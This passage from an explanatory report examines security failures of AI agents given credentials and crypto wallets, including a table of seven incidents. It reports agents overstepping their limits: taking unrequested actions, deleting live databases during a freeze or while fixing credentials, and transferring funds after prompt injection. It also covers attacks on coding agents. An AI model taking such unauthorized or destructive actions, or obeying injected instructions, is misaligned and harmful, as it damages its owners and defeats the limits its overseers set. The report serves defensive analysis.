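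Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. One study in Rashidi's survey found harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent under realistic instructions. Most such actions would do little damage, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps a day has many chances to take a damaging one. None of the survey's papers on access control addressed this problem.

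Another weakness the survey points out is that every enforcement system it covers takes the policy as given and doesn't deal with mistakes in writing it. At PocketOS and Vercel, the mistake was in the permission. Railway's system did exactly what the token allowed, and as far as anyone has reported, Google's did too.

The software that enforces permissions can have faults too. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only got a model to say something. Anthropic had separately fixed a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project steal the user's access keys before the user confirmed that they trusted the project.

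Some designs assume that mistakes will happen and make them reversible. One groups an agent's actions into units that the system can undo, and its developers reported undoing every unit in their own tests. This would have suited Lemkin and Crane, but it would have done little for Pash, because a system can undo changes to its own files but not a payment on a public blockchain.

Rashidi found that researchers have almost never compared isolation (confining the agent to a closed-off environment) with access control on the same tests. These experiments also don't compare a scoped token with a funded account. To compare them, researchers would have to give the same agent the same shopping tasks and attacks under both designs, and count the money lost and the orders completed.

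### Comparing the failures

| Incident | What the agent or operator held | Cause | Reach | How it ended | Loss and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | A wallet | Dashboard break-in, according to the maintainer | One wallet | The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys | About $100,000; no reported recovery |
| Replit, July 2025 | Access to a live database | Agent acted during a freeze | One user's database | The deletion finished | Business records; recovered |
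| Drift, August 2025 | Customers' OAuth tokens | Theft from Drift's servers | 22 companies confirmed, over 700 possible | Providers canceled the tokens | Copied records; not recoverable |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | A wallet | Agent lost its memory of the balance | One holding in one wallet | The transfer finished | Coins that sold for about $40,000; no reported recovery |
| Context AI and Vercel, April 2026 | An "Allow All" OAuth token | Theft from Context AI's servers | Some Vercel customers, possibly other organizations | Vercel investigated and customers replaced secrets | Copied secrets; replaceable |
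| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token with access to the whole account | Agent tried to fix a credential problem | PocketOS and its rental customers | The deletion finished | Live database; recovered within days |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | A wallet | Prompt injection | One holding in one wallet | The transfer finished | About $174,000; about 80 percent returned |

The table is fairly consistent with the conclusion that stolen tokens expose many organizations at once, while wallet losses are limited to one balance but rarely recovered. The reasons for this pattern are more complicated than they look.

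The Drift theft spread because one company stored tokens for hundreds of others. The agents in the Replit and PocketOS incidents also used borrowed access, but each damaged one company's database. An operator that stored the keys to 100,000 agent wallets on one server would be just as attractive to thieves as Drift was. How far a theft spreads depends more on how many customers' credentials are stored together than on whether they open accounts or wallets.

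Almost by definition, a wallet can't lose more than it contains, but in these cases the owner hadn't necessarily chosen that amount. Pash put in $50,000, and strangers then added coins worth several times as much on paper. Nobody at xAI set a limit for Grok's wallet. A household that wants to risk no more than $500 should therefore limit what it puts into the agent's account and also move out any surplus, including refunds and gifts.

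Recovery depended on what was lost. Lemkin and Crane got their databases back because copies existed. Companies can replace a stolen password, but they can't take back a customer list once a thief has copied it. All three wallets held cryptocurrency, so the payments were final. None of the cases involved a prepaid card, where the owner might be able to dispute a charge, or a brokerage account like Robinhood's, where the agent can't send money out. The problem may therefore be specific to blockchains rather than common to all funded accounts. Most of Grok's money was still returned, apparently because people identified the attacker.

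The incidents give some support to enforcing limits outside the model. Lemkin's freeze and Crane's written safety rules both failed, while the limit on Drift's email tokens held even after a thief had them. But enforced limits need upkeep, as Bankr found when its block on Grok stopped working after somebody rewrote the program.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Seven incidents can show how things go wrong but not how often, because nobody has published a reliable count of wallets or credentials that agents used without trouble. Three losses would be 0.3 percent of 1,000 agent wallets, but only 0.0003 percent of a million.

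Borrowed credentials would also produce more incidents simply because they are more common. Survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggest that about a third of organizations run agents on credentials inherited from people, in addition to the many that use shared keys. They also cite an analysis of 27 million accounts and keys belonging to software, which found that these outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. Most aren't for AI agents, but the figure gives some idea of how many credentials there are to steal.

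News reports favor strange stories, so an agent that gives away a fortune because of a sick uncle is more likely to be covered than one that overpays for milk. Blockchain losses are also unusually visible because anyone can see a wallet's transactions, while a bank customer who loses $400 to an agent may tell only the bank. Public databases don't correct for this when they rely on the same reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, its entry on Grok's wallet, attributes nearly every step to reports or allegations and gives a value of $200,000, higher than BeInCrypto's figure.

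All seven incidents also happened before OpenAI launched Dots and ChatGPT Wallet and before Meta launched Muse. They involved companies, developers and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who may take more risks than a household buying groceries but know more about credentials.

Operators could fill part of the gap by publishing how many agents had live credentials or balances each month, and how many disputed actions followed. But those counts would miss the unauthorized actions an agent could still take, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends checking as well as what the agent did. PocketOS's token could have deleted the database on any day since Crane created it, but a count of incidents would have recorded all of those days as safe.
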